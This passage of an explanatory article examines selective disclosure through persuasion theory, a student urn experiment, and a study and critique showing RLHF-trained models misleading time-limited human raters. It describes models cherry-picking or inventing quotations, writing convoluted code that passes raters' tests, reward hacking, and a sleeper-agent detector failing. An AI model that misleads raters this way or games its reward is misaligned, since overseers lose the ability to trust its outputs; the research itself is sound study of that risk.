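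Now the sender has a 50% chance of being able to run one more test in secret. When the receiver thinks the product has a 1/3 chance of being good, proof that it is good would raise sales from two units to three, so the receiver takes silence as bad news. The receiver's estimate drops below 1/3, and the receiver buys nothing.

The sender has to adopt a less ambitious plan. The formula that Dai and colleagues derive for such cases gives average sales of at most 1.05 units. Revealing everything would give 0.6 units, so suspicion removes a quarter of what the sender could have gained from persuasion. With other numbers the loss can be much larger, approaching the whole gain in an extreme case. But if the number of tests is almost certain to be a particular value, some equilibrium gives the sender nearly the full-commitment payoff.

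*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) finds that a sender sometimes doesn't need even the public test. In its example, a customer initially thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. If the seller could commit to a test, it would choose one that every good product and one third of the bad ones pass, and the customer would adopt two thirds of the time.

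Suppose instead that the seller tests in secret, with a 50% chance of being limited to one test, a 25% chance of being limited to two, and so on. The seller then uses a stricter test, which a bad product has only a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, repeats it as often as possible and shows any pass. One third of bad products end up with a pass to show. If the customer knew the pass came from a single test, they would put the probability that the product is good at 0.83. Because there may have been hidden attempts, they lower it to 0.75, and they adopt the product.

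This works because the seller can choose a test strong enough to persuade the customer even after the discount. A policy quoting from a fixed story cannot make the story's sentences stronger evidence, so Milgrom's model, in which the quality of evidence is fixed, fits that case better. A policy that can generate new evidence is closer to Arieli and Stewart's seller. Their result also depends on what the customer would believe after an unexpected disclosure. Their main theorem places no restrictions on those beliefs, whereas Dai and colleagues require that the customer not believe anything the disclosed evidence rules out.

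### What 414 students chose to show

Farina and colleagues recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia University and New York University in 2023. Each student took part in one of six treatments, which combined a K of 1 or 3 with an N equal to K, 10 or 50. Students kept the role of sender or receiver for 30 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each round. Everyone knew N and K.

In each round, the sender saw the urn's colour and the letters on the N balls, then disclosed up to K of them. The receiver answered with a guess from 0 to 1. The sender earned more for a higher guess, and the receiver's payment rule rewarded reporting the true probability that the urn was red. Afterwards both students saw the colour, all N balls, the message, the guess and the payoffs. This is more feedback than most people get about selective evidence. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds, when the students had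 some experience.

The model has other equilibria, including one in which senders disclose nothing because receivers would distrust anything they disclosed. Farina and colleagues test the equilibrium in which senders show their best K balls. Only in this equilibrium do receivers always respond more favorably to a better message, and average guesses followed that pattern in 90% of the comparisons between a better and a worse message.

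Senders withheld evidence mainly when they couldn't pick from a larger set. When they had only as many balls as they were allowed to show (N equalled K), they disclosed about two thirds of them, less than the theory predicts. With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they disclosed between 95% and 100% of the number allowed, so a rule forcing them to disclose K signals would change little in those treatments. Requiring a policy always to supply quotations would likewise change little, because a selective sender would supply them anyway.

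Farina and colleagues measured how favourable the messages were by scoring an A as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a missing ball as 1. Balls shown at random would average 2.5. To measure how informative the messages were, they used the correlation between the urn's true colour and the guesses of an ideal Bayesian who knew how senders in that treatment behaved. A correlation of 1 would mean the messages revealed the colour perfectly.

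| Treatment | Average score of messages | Predicted score | Information in messages | Predicted information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 2.31 | 2.57 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 3.63 | 3.83 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 3.61 | 4.00 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 3.24 | 3.52 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 3.54 | 3.98 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

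The scores rose sharply once senders had a choice, as predicted. With K = 3, the information in the messages rose at ten balls and then fell at fifty, a pattern that Fishman and Hagerty's work suggests is possible. Fifty-six percent of senders followed the predicted strategy in at least 80% of rounds.

The prediction is least accurate at N = 50, where the messages revealed far more than predicted. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority of senders they call deception-averse. These students showed their best balls when the urn was red, but when it was yellow they held back good balls that would have misled the receiver, and often showed bad ones. They made up 9% of senders with K = 3 and N = 10, and 17% with K = 3 and N = 50. In the K = 3, N = 10 treatment, they averaged 32 points a round, compared with 60 for senders who played close to the predicted strategy.

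A policy trained only on approval gets no reward for such restraint, so people may need to discount its favorable evidence more heavily than the students' evidence. Other parts of post-training could teach a policy something like an aversion to deception, but the persuasion model would not predict that aversion.

### How far receivers discounted

Receivers recognised that evidence is weaker when the sender can choose what to show. When a sender showed a single A, the average guess was 0.82 if the sender had drawn one ball and 0.64 if the sender had drawn fifty. The first figure matches Bayes' rule, but the second is well above 0.50, the correct guess if every sender always showed the best ball.

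Some of that excess was justified, because senders' aversion to deception made an A more trustworthy than the theory assumes. Farina and colleagues therefore compared each guess with how often the urn was actually red when that message was sent. By this standard, receivers who saw one ball selected from fifty still overestimated the probability of red by about 10 percentage points on average.

They also measured how much receivers adjusted when N changed, and found that receivers made about two thirds to four fifths of the necessary correction. Among messages with the same score and K = 1, guesses were 19 points lower at ten balls than at one, but should have been 29 points lower. At fifty balls they were 17 points lower and should have been 26. With K = 3, guesses dropped 25 points at ten balls and 28 at fifty, but should have dropped 31 and 43.

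| Treatment | Average overestimate (percentage points) | Information in messages | Information in receivers' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 6.6 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 5.2 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 12.1 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Receivers were too optimistic in all six treatments, although the evidence is weaker for K = 3 and N = 10. They also missed much of the information in the messages. With three balls out of fifty, the correlation between their guesses and the truth was only 0.15. Theory predicts 0.22 for fully selective senders and Bayesian receivers, even though the actual senders were more honest than the theory assumes.

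In theory, showing the receiver more balls (a larger K) always helps. In practice, when the sender had ten balls to choose from, showing three instead of one raised the correlation between guesses and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. When the sender had fifty, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Receivers made errors of similar size about missing evidence and selected evidence. When a sender could have shown everything but showed nothing, receivers overestimated the probability of red by 10 percentage points with K = 1 and 15 points with K = 3. When they saw selected evidence, they overestimated it by 5 to 12 points. Selected evidence caused more error overall because receivers saw it in nearly every round when N was large, while complete silence was much less common, even in the treatments where N equalled K.

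Farina and colleagues can account for both errors with one change to the theory. They assume that some receivers are naive, treating a selected ball as a random one and learning nothing from silence, while the rest reason correctly. The naive share is the same in every treatment, so they cannot fit each result by assuming a different amount of naivety. The model's overestimates vary with the treatment and the kind of evidence as they do in the data.

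If correct receivers guessed 0.50 and naive ones guessed 0.82, the average guess of 0.64 implies that roughly 44% were naive. This estimate is probably too high because it ignores the deception-averse senders who made some optimism reasonable. The same average could also arise if every receiver partly discounted the ball and guessed 0.64. With an approval threshold of 0.7, 44% of raters would approve an answer backed by an A in the first case, and none would in the second. Predicting an approval rate therefore requires knowing how beliefs vary between raters as well as their average.

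The receivers in this experiment had several advantages over a person judging a language model's output. They knew the size of the pool, the number of signals the sender could show and the sender's incentive, and they saw the full set of balls after every round. This feedback seems to matter. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simpler game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what the senders had left out. The senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld.

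## What did the main experiment with time-limited raters find?

The raters in the main RLHF experiment knew much less about the sender than the students in the urn experiment did. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues gave them three minutes to judge a model's answer and the argument that came with it.

The experiment tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers even though nobody intends it to. The researchers call this U-Sophistry, where the U stands for "unintended". They call it I-Sophistry when researchers induce misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on malicious examples. They reasoned that if ordinary RLHF produces U-Sophistry, approval should rise more than correctness, and the evaluation error rate and false positive rate should also rise.

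### The tasks and the models

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer choices for each QuALITY question, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy had to pick one and argue for it.

The programming task used difficult algorithmic problems from APPS. Each problem has a reference solution and a set of unit tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. Problems have 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. "Wrong" therefore covers a wider range here than on the reading task, since a wrong program may fail anywhere from one test to all of them.

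Both policies were small models with seven billion parameters. For reading, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 531 answers and arguments from a debate experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023). For programming, they fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. These fine-tuned models are the "before RLHF" models in every comparison. To produce the "after RLHF" models, they trained them further with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 8,525 reading questions or 2,165 programming problems.

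### Three stand-ins for human approval

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with a different reward each time, and the programming model once.

The "task-specific" reading reward came from a reward model that imitates people's judgements of answers and arguments. Those judgements came from a debate study by Khan and colleagues (2024), who asked their judges to do their best without a time limit. Any weakness for bad arguments that this reward model learned therefore came from people who were not in a hurry. The "general" reading reward came from a reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' outputs.

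For programming, Wen and colleagues did not have enough human judgements to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs in a pilot study. Those raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A program therefore earned 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were those that the most programs from the initial model could pass.

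This is RLHF only in a loose sense, since no human judgement enters the reward directly. Still, the reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

The results below are as Wen and colleagues report them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that bugs in this training setup may explain a significant portion of these results.

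### The raters and the questions

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork for the reading task, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten practice arguments, and the team dropped those with very low accuracy, particularly anyone who agreed blindly with the model, leaving 35. For programming, 10 of 20 recruits remained after a similar trial, most of them students of computer science or electronic engineering. The other 10 had been careless or submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT's. This screening probably made the raters more sceptical than an unscreened group.

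On the reading task, the screen showed the question and the argument above the story. On the programming task, raters had ten minutes and could run the program on their own inputs, but they could not copy the code out of the interface to ask a chatbot about it.

In the programming task, raters' pay depended on confidence as well as accuracy. A correct verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. A wrong verdict earned $1 at 100% confidence and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" also earned $2. A rater who thinks a program is 60% likely to be correct can expect $5.80 for calling it correct with full confidence, $3.20 for calling it correct at 75%, and $2 for answering "unsure". Full confidence always has the highest expected payment, however weak the rater's opinion, which is a good reason to heed Wen and colleagues' warning against treating the confidence figures as probabilities.

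For each comparison, raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF on the same 250 questions. Wen and colleagues drew 200 of these from a balanced mix of questions that both models got right and questions that both got wrong, and the other 50 from questions that only one model got right. They reweighted the judgements to reflect how common each kind of question was when calculating correctness, approval and the evaluation error rate. No rater saw the same question twice.

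### Approval, errors and false positives

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

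Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points. The paper's abstract reports a "24.1%" increase in false positives for reading, which is a rise of 24.1 percentage points, from 41.0% to 65.1%.

The reading task was hard for the raters even before RLHF, when their error rate was only 7 to 9 percentage points lower than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than random guessing.

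The size of the rise in false positives is uncertain, because the false positive rate uses only the roughly 100 questions per setup that both models got wrong. If each output received one judgement and the judgements are independent, the 24-point rise in reading and the 18-point rise in programming each have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The starting figures for reading also give an idea of the noise, since the same initial model had a false positive rate of 41.0% in the comparison for one reward and 46.7% in the comparison for the other. The two comparisons used different sets of questions because each set depended on what the trained model got wrong.

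The error rate went up for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters do not explain the increase. Wen and colleagues tested whether the average change per rater could be due to chance and obtained p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is borderline, as one might expect with ten raters.

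### Which outputs gained the extra approval?

The published figures also show roughly where the extra approvals went. Let *W* be the share of all outputs that are wrong and approved. Both the approval rate and the evaluation error rate include *W*, so adding the two gives

approval rate + evaluation error rate = correctness + 2*W*

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points, errors rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8, so *W* rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Nearly all of the gain in approval therefore came from wrong answers. The same is true for programming if correctness stayed about the same there, because approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4.

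Training on the task-specific reward had a different effect, making raters more likely to approve wrong answers and less likely to approve correct ones. Approval rose by 6.0 points and raters' errors by 15.6. With correctness unchanged, this means the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by about 10.8 points. That is more than the total rise in approval, so the share that were correct and approved must have fallen by nearly 5 points.

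Raters also became more confident when they were wrong. On the reading task, they marked more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence after RLHF. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that programmers know these problems are hard and hesitate to declare any program free of bugs. Their caution was probably real, because the payment scheme gave them a strong incentive to claim 100%.

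### How the arguments misled raters

To see what had changed, Wen and colleagues compared arguments from before and after RLHF and read raters' reasons for their verdicts.

The paper's example of cherry-picking comes from a story about beings called the Belphins, who govern Earth. The question is whether the Belphins are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the model chose the alien race both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it supported this answer by quoting a character named Ludovick, who insists that he is happy and so is everyone else apart from a few killjoys. The rater objected that this did not rule out robots. After RLHF, the model quoted the Belphins themselves, who say "We come from beyond the stars", and added that they breathe different air and have a different physiology. This time the rater found the argument accurate.

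The line about the stars sounds decisive, but robots could come from beyond the stars too. A rater would have to find other passages about the Belphins to learn which answer is right, and nothing in the argument indicates that such passages exist. The model was already picking unrepresentative quotations before RLHF, and it chose them better afterward.

The model's fabricated evidence also became more convincing after RLHF. Another question asks how the Martians in a story differ from people on Earth, and the correct answer is that they value material possessions more. Both before and after RLHF, the model answered that they are much dirtier. Before RLHF, it invented quotations about the Martians' guttural speech and lack of interest in recreation, and the rater complained that some of the evidence was nonsense and some supported the other answer. After RLHF, it invented a line about being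 late for a bath and another about an apartment in complete disorder, and the rater called this evidence convincing. On a careful reading, the bath line doesn't support the answer, because the argument attributes it to an Earthman apologising for his own party's smell.

Wen and colleagues do not count how often cherry-picking or fabrication occurs, before or after RLHF. Their examples show that both happen and that raters sometimes accept the result. It is unknown how much of the 24-point rise in false positives came from genuine quotations and how much from invented ones. A text search like the one GopherCite ran on its quotations could at least have separated the two.

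Some of the examples that Wen and colleagues put in other categories also involve leaving things out. One question asks whether the robots in a story feel (A) protective or (B) neutral towards humans. The model wrongly chose B both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, its argument included the line that the robots were "programmed to be kind and helpful to human beings", which the rater used to reject the answer. After RLHF, the argument omitted that line and consisted of a single quotation about machines that are predictable and obedient. Wen and colleagues describe this change as an improvement in consistency, but the omission also matches the behaviour of Milgrom's salesman.

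In another case, the rater had to decide whether the story's example of a pilot's schizophrenic tendencies was his dreams about his wife or his belief that an old faucet was a radium pistol. The trained model argued for the dreams, the wrong answer, and the rater agreed, partly because the argument didn't mention a pistol. The rater took this omission as evidence against the pistol answer, whereas a sceptical reader would have wondered why the argument ignored that option.

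A third rater reacted more cautiously. The question was how two kinds of open-access journal differ, and the trained model's argument relied on the terms "green" and "gold" without defining them. The rater noticed the missing definitions and lowered their confidence to 75%, but still approved the wrong answer. These are single comments on hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common either reaction was.

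The journal argument also contains a subtle fallacy. Each statement is plausible, but one does not follow from those before it. Wen and colleagues found that the initial model's fallacies were easier to spot.

### Programs that passed the raters' own tests

In programming, the raters chose the evidence themselves by deciding which tests to run. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all three to five of a rater's tests, even though training had not used those tests.

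One problem is to find the longest word in a text and the number of words inside parentheses. The initial model's program failed the rater's first test and every APPS test. The trained model's program passed four tests from the rater, who concluded it was certainly correct, but it passed 26.8% of the APPS tests.

That program was at least somewhat better than its predecessor. In another pair, the trained model's program was worse, passing 26.8% of the APPS tests compared with 58.3% for the initial model's, but it passed every test its rater tried. The initial model's program put its main logic in a short separate function, where the rater could easily see the mistake. The trained model's program used nested loops and conditions with no such function, so the rater relied on testing instead.

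Wen and colleagues measured this difference across the wrong programs. After RLHF, these programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. They were also less likely to contain the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests that people write. A more modest explanation also fits the results. The model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, and the raters' tests were easy in much the same way, so programs that earned the reward tended to satisfy the raters. In either case, the model was not selecting evidence to show anyone, so the programming results are a poorer test of theories about cherry-picking than the reading results.

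### Did the raters try less hard, or would any training have done this?

The programming task provides some evidence that raters' extra mistakes after RLHF were not due to less effort. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests with greater variety, but still made more errors. The reading data are less informative. Raters used the full three minutes for both models, so they didn't stop early, but we don't know how they used the time.

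Wen and colleagues also tested whether any reinforcement learning might have had this effect, whatever it rewarded. They trained further models on true correctness, rewarding them for choosing the right answer or for passing all the APPS tests. Raters judged the outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved this time, so the training code could teach the tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had in the models trained on stand-ins for human approval.

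For programming, this comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well, because both runs rewarded programs for passing tests and only the number and difficulty of the tests changed. Raters of the correctness-trained programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

The reading comparison is harder to interpret. The correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing in training made the arguments better. Raters generally found the arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure, which counts as not approving. The lower false positive rate could therefore reflect poor arguments for right and wrong answers alike. Separating honest from misleading persuasion would require a run that rewarded good arguments only for correct answers.

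### Looking for the errors inside the model

A detector that uses the model's internal activity might catch wrong programs that raters miss. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built one for a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. Their detector scored 99.3% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their programming model, replacing the original calculation with a small neural network and trying many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing.

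They conclude that success in detecting I-Sophistry is a poor guide to detecting U-Sophistry. The failure to detect U-Sophistry is also relevant to whether the policy has information that its output is wrong, as the sender in a persuasion model would. A sleeper agent has learned to produce good code in one situation and bad code in another, so its internal activity must differ between the two. A small model that cannot solve a problem may have no such difference to detect. The failure would therefore fit a mistaken policy better than one that withholds that information, but it is weak evidence because a better detector might succeed.

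### Limits of the experiment

Wen and colleagues tested only long-passage reading and algorithmic programming. They expect the result to extend to other tasks because human judgement has weaknesses there too, but they have no data to show this. They also asked raters only whether the whole output was correct. Asking raters to mark individual claims or steps might make them harder to mislead.

All the raters had relevant experience, and Wen and colleagues did not compare stronger raters with weaker ones. They also did not vary the time limits, so the results cannot show whether allowing more than three minutes with the story would have brought the false positive rate back down.

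## Does that finding survive a check of how the models were trained?

Chandna and colleagues set out to extend the experiment by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. They first reran the published code for the reading task, got some odd results, and went through the code to find out why. They found that the models received far less of each story during training than a reader of the paper would assume. They posted their critique on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

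### How much of the story the models saw

The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, or about 360 words, before passing it to the policy. The average QuALITY text is more than ten times as long. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama-2-7B can take in at most 4,096 tokens, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code. A rater reading at normal speed for three minutes could read about twice as much of a story as the policy received in training.

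To estimate how often the opening was enough, Chandna and colleagues gave another language model, GPT-4o, the full story, the opening, the question and both answers, and asked whether the opening alone unambiguously settled which answer was correct. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. It seems able to do this reliably, since it chose the correct answer from the full story 95% and 92% of the time, respectively. But the standard is strict, because an opening can make one answer more likely without settling the question.

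A policy that answered correctly whenever the opening was sufficient, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 56% of the time. That leaves little room for training to improve on the original model's starting accuracy of about 52%. This limit is hard to reconcile with one of the original results, in which the reading model's accuracy improved when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for true correctness instead of approval. If those runs used the same shortened stories, the model must have found some useful clues in the openings or in the wording of the answers.

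The reward models scored each output using only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, not the story. The task-specific reward model had no access to the stories during training either. Without the story, a reward model cannot distinguish real quotations from invented ones, or representative quotations from unrepresentative ones. It can only score how closely an argument resembles those that people preferred or accepted.

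Wen and colleagues list the inputs for each stage of training in an appendix. For the reading task, the list includes the question and answer options but not the story. A reader could easily take the omission for shorthand, especially since the policy did receive part of the story. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper never mentions that the story was truncated or explains why the reward models didn't receive it.

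### A milder problem in the programming task

The code for the programming task also limited the problem description and the program to 384 tokens each. Chandna and colleagues added an end marker to every description and found that truncation removed it in 30 to 35% of cases, so the policy may have been missing information it needed. Some reference solutions were also too long for the output limit.

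These limits could have contributed to the hard-to-read programs that misled raters. A model whose output might be cut off could learn to write denser code, and one given only part of the problem may add branches for cases that the missing text might mention. But Chandna and colleagues consider the problem less serious than the one in the reading task, and would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model to check.

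The programming reward was also better grounded than the reading rewards, because it depended on running the program against two real tests. So the programming result is now the more reliable half of the original evidence, although it does not involve cherry-picking.

### What happened when they repeated the training

Chandna and colleagues focused on the reading task with the general reward, which is based on Chatbot Arena. Using roughly the original setup, they found the same pattern as before, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. This is a form of reward hacking, or raising the reward without doing what it is supposed to measure.

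They also noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The skew began before reinforcement learning, since the initial model that came with the published code already answered B 88.5% of the time. The original team had not known about this.

Always choosing one letter is a reasonable strategy for a policy that cannot work out the answer and receives no penalty for guessing. It then has only the argument left to optimize. The models that the human raters judged may or may not have done the same. The published examples include arguments from trained models for both A and B, but there were two trained reading models, and they could have settled on different letters.

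Chandna and colleagues then made three changes:

1. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens.
2. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
3. They rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned first and answered last, and so that the reward model's instructions resembled those in the debate study by Khan and colleagues (2024).

With all three changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Another training run isolated the effect of the missing text by using the first and third changes without the second, so the policy again received only an opening and the reward model received no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall as it had in the original setup.

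| Run | Model | Story text for the policy | Story text for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens | None | About 52% → 50% |
| Reproduction | Llama-2-7B | First 482 tokens | None | Fell slightly |
| All three changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Full story | Full story | 49% → 72% |
| Text withheld again | Llama-3.1-8B | Opening only | None | Stayed near 50% |

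For the run with all three changes, Chandna and colleagues report an initial accuracy of 49% and a final accuracy of 72%, but describe the training curve as rising from 36% to 70%. The curve probably starts lower because the new format put the answer last, and early in training the model sometimes reached its length limit before giving one. If it was right on half of the answers it completed, a score of 36% would mean that about 28% of outputs had no usable answer. The increase from 49% to 72% is the better measure of how much the model's reading improved, because some of the increase from 36% came from learning to finish its outputs.

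### How much the reruns explain

The last two rows of the table are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the available text. They show that a policy trained on this kind of reward can learn to answer correctly if it and the reward model can read the story. The policy's failure to improve in the original experiment is therefore weak evidence of what RLHF does when the task is solvable.

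Chandna and colleagues make a stronger claim in one place, that the missing text entirely accounts for the reward hacking. Their last run counts against this, because they withheld the text again and accuracy did not fall. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent the fall. They did not test these two changes separately, but argue that the original result looks fragile in either case, because it would depend on an older model or on details of the prompts.

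The prompts may matter more than the paper suggests. The new instructions tell the policy that a checker will mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and tell the reward model not to trust unverified ones. If the researchers kept this check when they withheld the story, it could have made the policy less likely to invent evidence, which the original setup did nothing to prevent.

The two studies also used different criteria. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the reward rises and accuracy falls. Wen and colleagues looked for approval to rise by more than correctness, which can happen even if correctness doesn't fall. In the run with the text withheld again, the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, so the policy could have been learning to write more convincing arguments for its guesses.

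Only human ratings could show whether the retrained policy still misleads people, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people, so preventing the exploitation should largely prevent people from being misled. This is plausible, but accuracy and persuasiveness can rise together. Suppose that correctness rose from 49% to 72% and the false positive rate still rose from 47% to 70%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward. Out of 100 answers, raters would approve about 20 wrong ones after training, compared with 24 before, even though each wrong answer had become harder to catch.

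The task-specific reward, which produced the largest rise in evaluation errors, has also not been tested with the full story. Chandna and colleagues see no reason it would avoid the same problem. Each full-story run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and the team had a small academic budget.

The critique concerns why the trained models' outputs were more misleading and whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect. It doesn't cast doubt on the human ratings in the original study. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original experiment probably exaggerates how strong that incentive is.

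### How the original team replied

The LessWrong version of Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply in which the original team defends the truncation, the missing story and the description of the misleading behaviour as unintended.

The team replied that popular reinforcement-learning software commonly truncates inputs. They added that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other developers cannot. This makes truncation realistic in general, but not truncation that leaves most of the questions unanswerable. A developer with a limited budget could use shorter stories or keep only the questions that a story's opening answers.

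They said they withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long text against every answer. They also cited earlier experiments in which the judges could not read the whole story either, including the debate study that supplied their training judgements.

This is a better defence, because a reward model that imitates those judges should arguably have the information they had. But as Chandna and colleagues note, the judges had help that the reward model lacked. A tool showed them which quotations were real, and in some versions of the study they also heard from a second debater arguing for the other answer. The raters in the 2024 experiment had the story on screen and could read part of it or look up a quotation. A reward model with no story and no quotation check is therefore a poor stand-in for either group, and is closer to someone asking a chatbot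 about a document they have never seen.

The team called their trained model a "model organism", a term researchers use for a system they deliberately build with a flaw in order to study it. The team said they had designed the flaws in the reward but had not intended the model to deceive human raters. They had not told it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and they argued that using an exploitable reward does not make the result intentional.

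Wen and colleagues are right that nobody asked for misleading arguments, but their paper also claims that the behaviour emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". They contrast their work with a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues because that study used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". If the flaws in their own reward were also part of the design, the contrast is much weaker. Chandna and colleagues would reclassify the result as induced deception (I-Sophistry). Wen and colleagues' own suggestion that intention is a matter of degree seems more accurate. The experiment shows that when training makes honest success nearly impossible, a model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it.

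### Can a policy cherry-pick from a story it hasn't read?

Persuasion models assume that the sender's messages can depend on the truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor need not know whether the defendant is guilty, but must be able to order an investigation whose result depends on the defendant's guilt. Milgrom's salesman has seen all N pieces of evidence when he chooses which K to report. A policy that has seen only 9% of a story meets neither condition for most questions.

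In the basic model, the sender gains by making a strong case for every correct answer and only some of the wrong ones. A policy that cannot tell them apart has to make a strong case for the same share *s* of both. With a prior of *m*, the rater's probability after a strong case is

posterior = *ms* / (*ms* + (1 − *m*)*s*) = *m*

so the argument gives a Bayesian rater no reason to change their mind. If the prior is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, this rater approves nothing, whereas an informed sender could get 60% approval. If the prior is above the threshold, the rater approves everything regardless of the argument. Training an uninformed policy to argue better should not affect a Bayesian rater's approval in either case. Any rise in approval would have to come from raters who overestimate how much the arguments tell them, perhaps because they assume that the policy has read the story.

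A policy can also only quote selectively when it has more relevant sentences than it will quote. The story about the ferry pilot has ten relevant sentences in 4,000 words. If they fall at random places, the first 9% of the story contains fewer than two of them about 77% of the time, and a policy that quotes two sentences would then have to use an irrelevant line or invent one. The policy would have to leave out a relevant sentence only when the opening contains more than two, which happens about 5% of the time. Training on openings therefore gives a policy plenty of practice at fabrication but very little at choosing among conflicting passages.

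The paper's main example of cherry-picking, a question about whether the Belphins are robots or aliens, complicates this picture. The question comes from a short story by Smith (1958), in *The Blue Tower*, and both models' quotations are genuine. But the line "We come from beyond the stars" appears about 445 words into the story, and the initial model's quotation from Ludovick about 1,200 words in. Both are probably past the 482-token cut. The models may have had access to more of the story when producing outputs for the raters than in training, or they may have memorised it, since it is freely available online.

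Even so, it is hard to tell whether the trained model was hiding anything. In the first 360 words, Smith refers to the Belphins' "species" and does not mention machinery. Much later, a character repeats the rumour that they are robots, and later still a Belphin breaks apart into springs and gears. A reader who had seen only the opening could sensibly answer "an alien race" and honestly cite the quotation about the stars as a reason. The trained model's argument also includes a plain mistake, the claim that the Belphins breathe different air. In the story, a character finds it suspicious that they breathe the same air as humans.

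An example that Wen and colleagues present as fabrication also mixes material from the source with material that isn't in it. The question is about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model wrongly answered that publishers would end up with more funds, and the rater agreed because of the statistics it quoted. The first statistic, an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy, comes almost word for word from the opening of the source chapter. The next, an estimate for Australia that the model credits to Robert Kiley and colleagues, does not appear in the chapter. We would expect this mix from a model that can copy from the opening and has to make up the rest, but one example can't show that this happened generally.

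The reading result is therefore weak evidence about how models select evidence, though it at first seems the closest match to Milgrom's model. A proper test would need a policy that has read the whole story, a check that removes invented quotations, and a record of the relevant passages each argument leaves out. Chandna and colleagues' repaired setup provides the full story and uses prompts that discourage invented quotations, but they did not show its outputs to human raters.

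## What do other studies show about selective truth in trained models?

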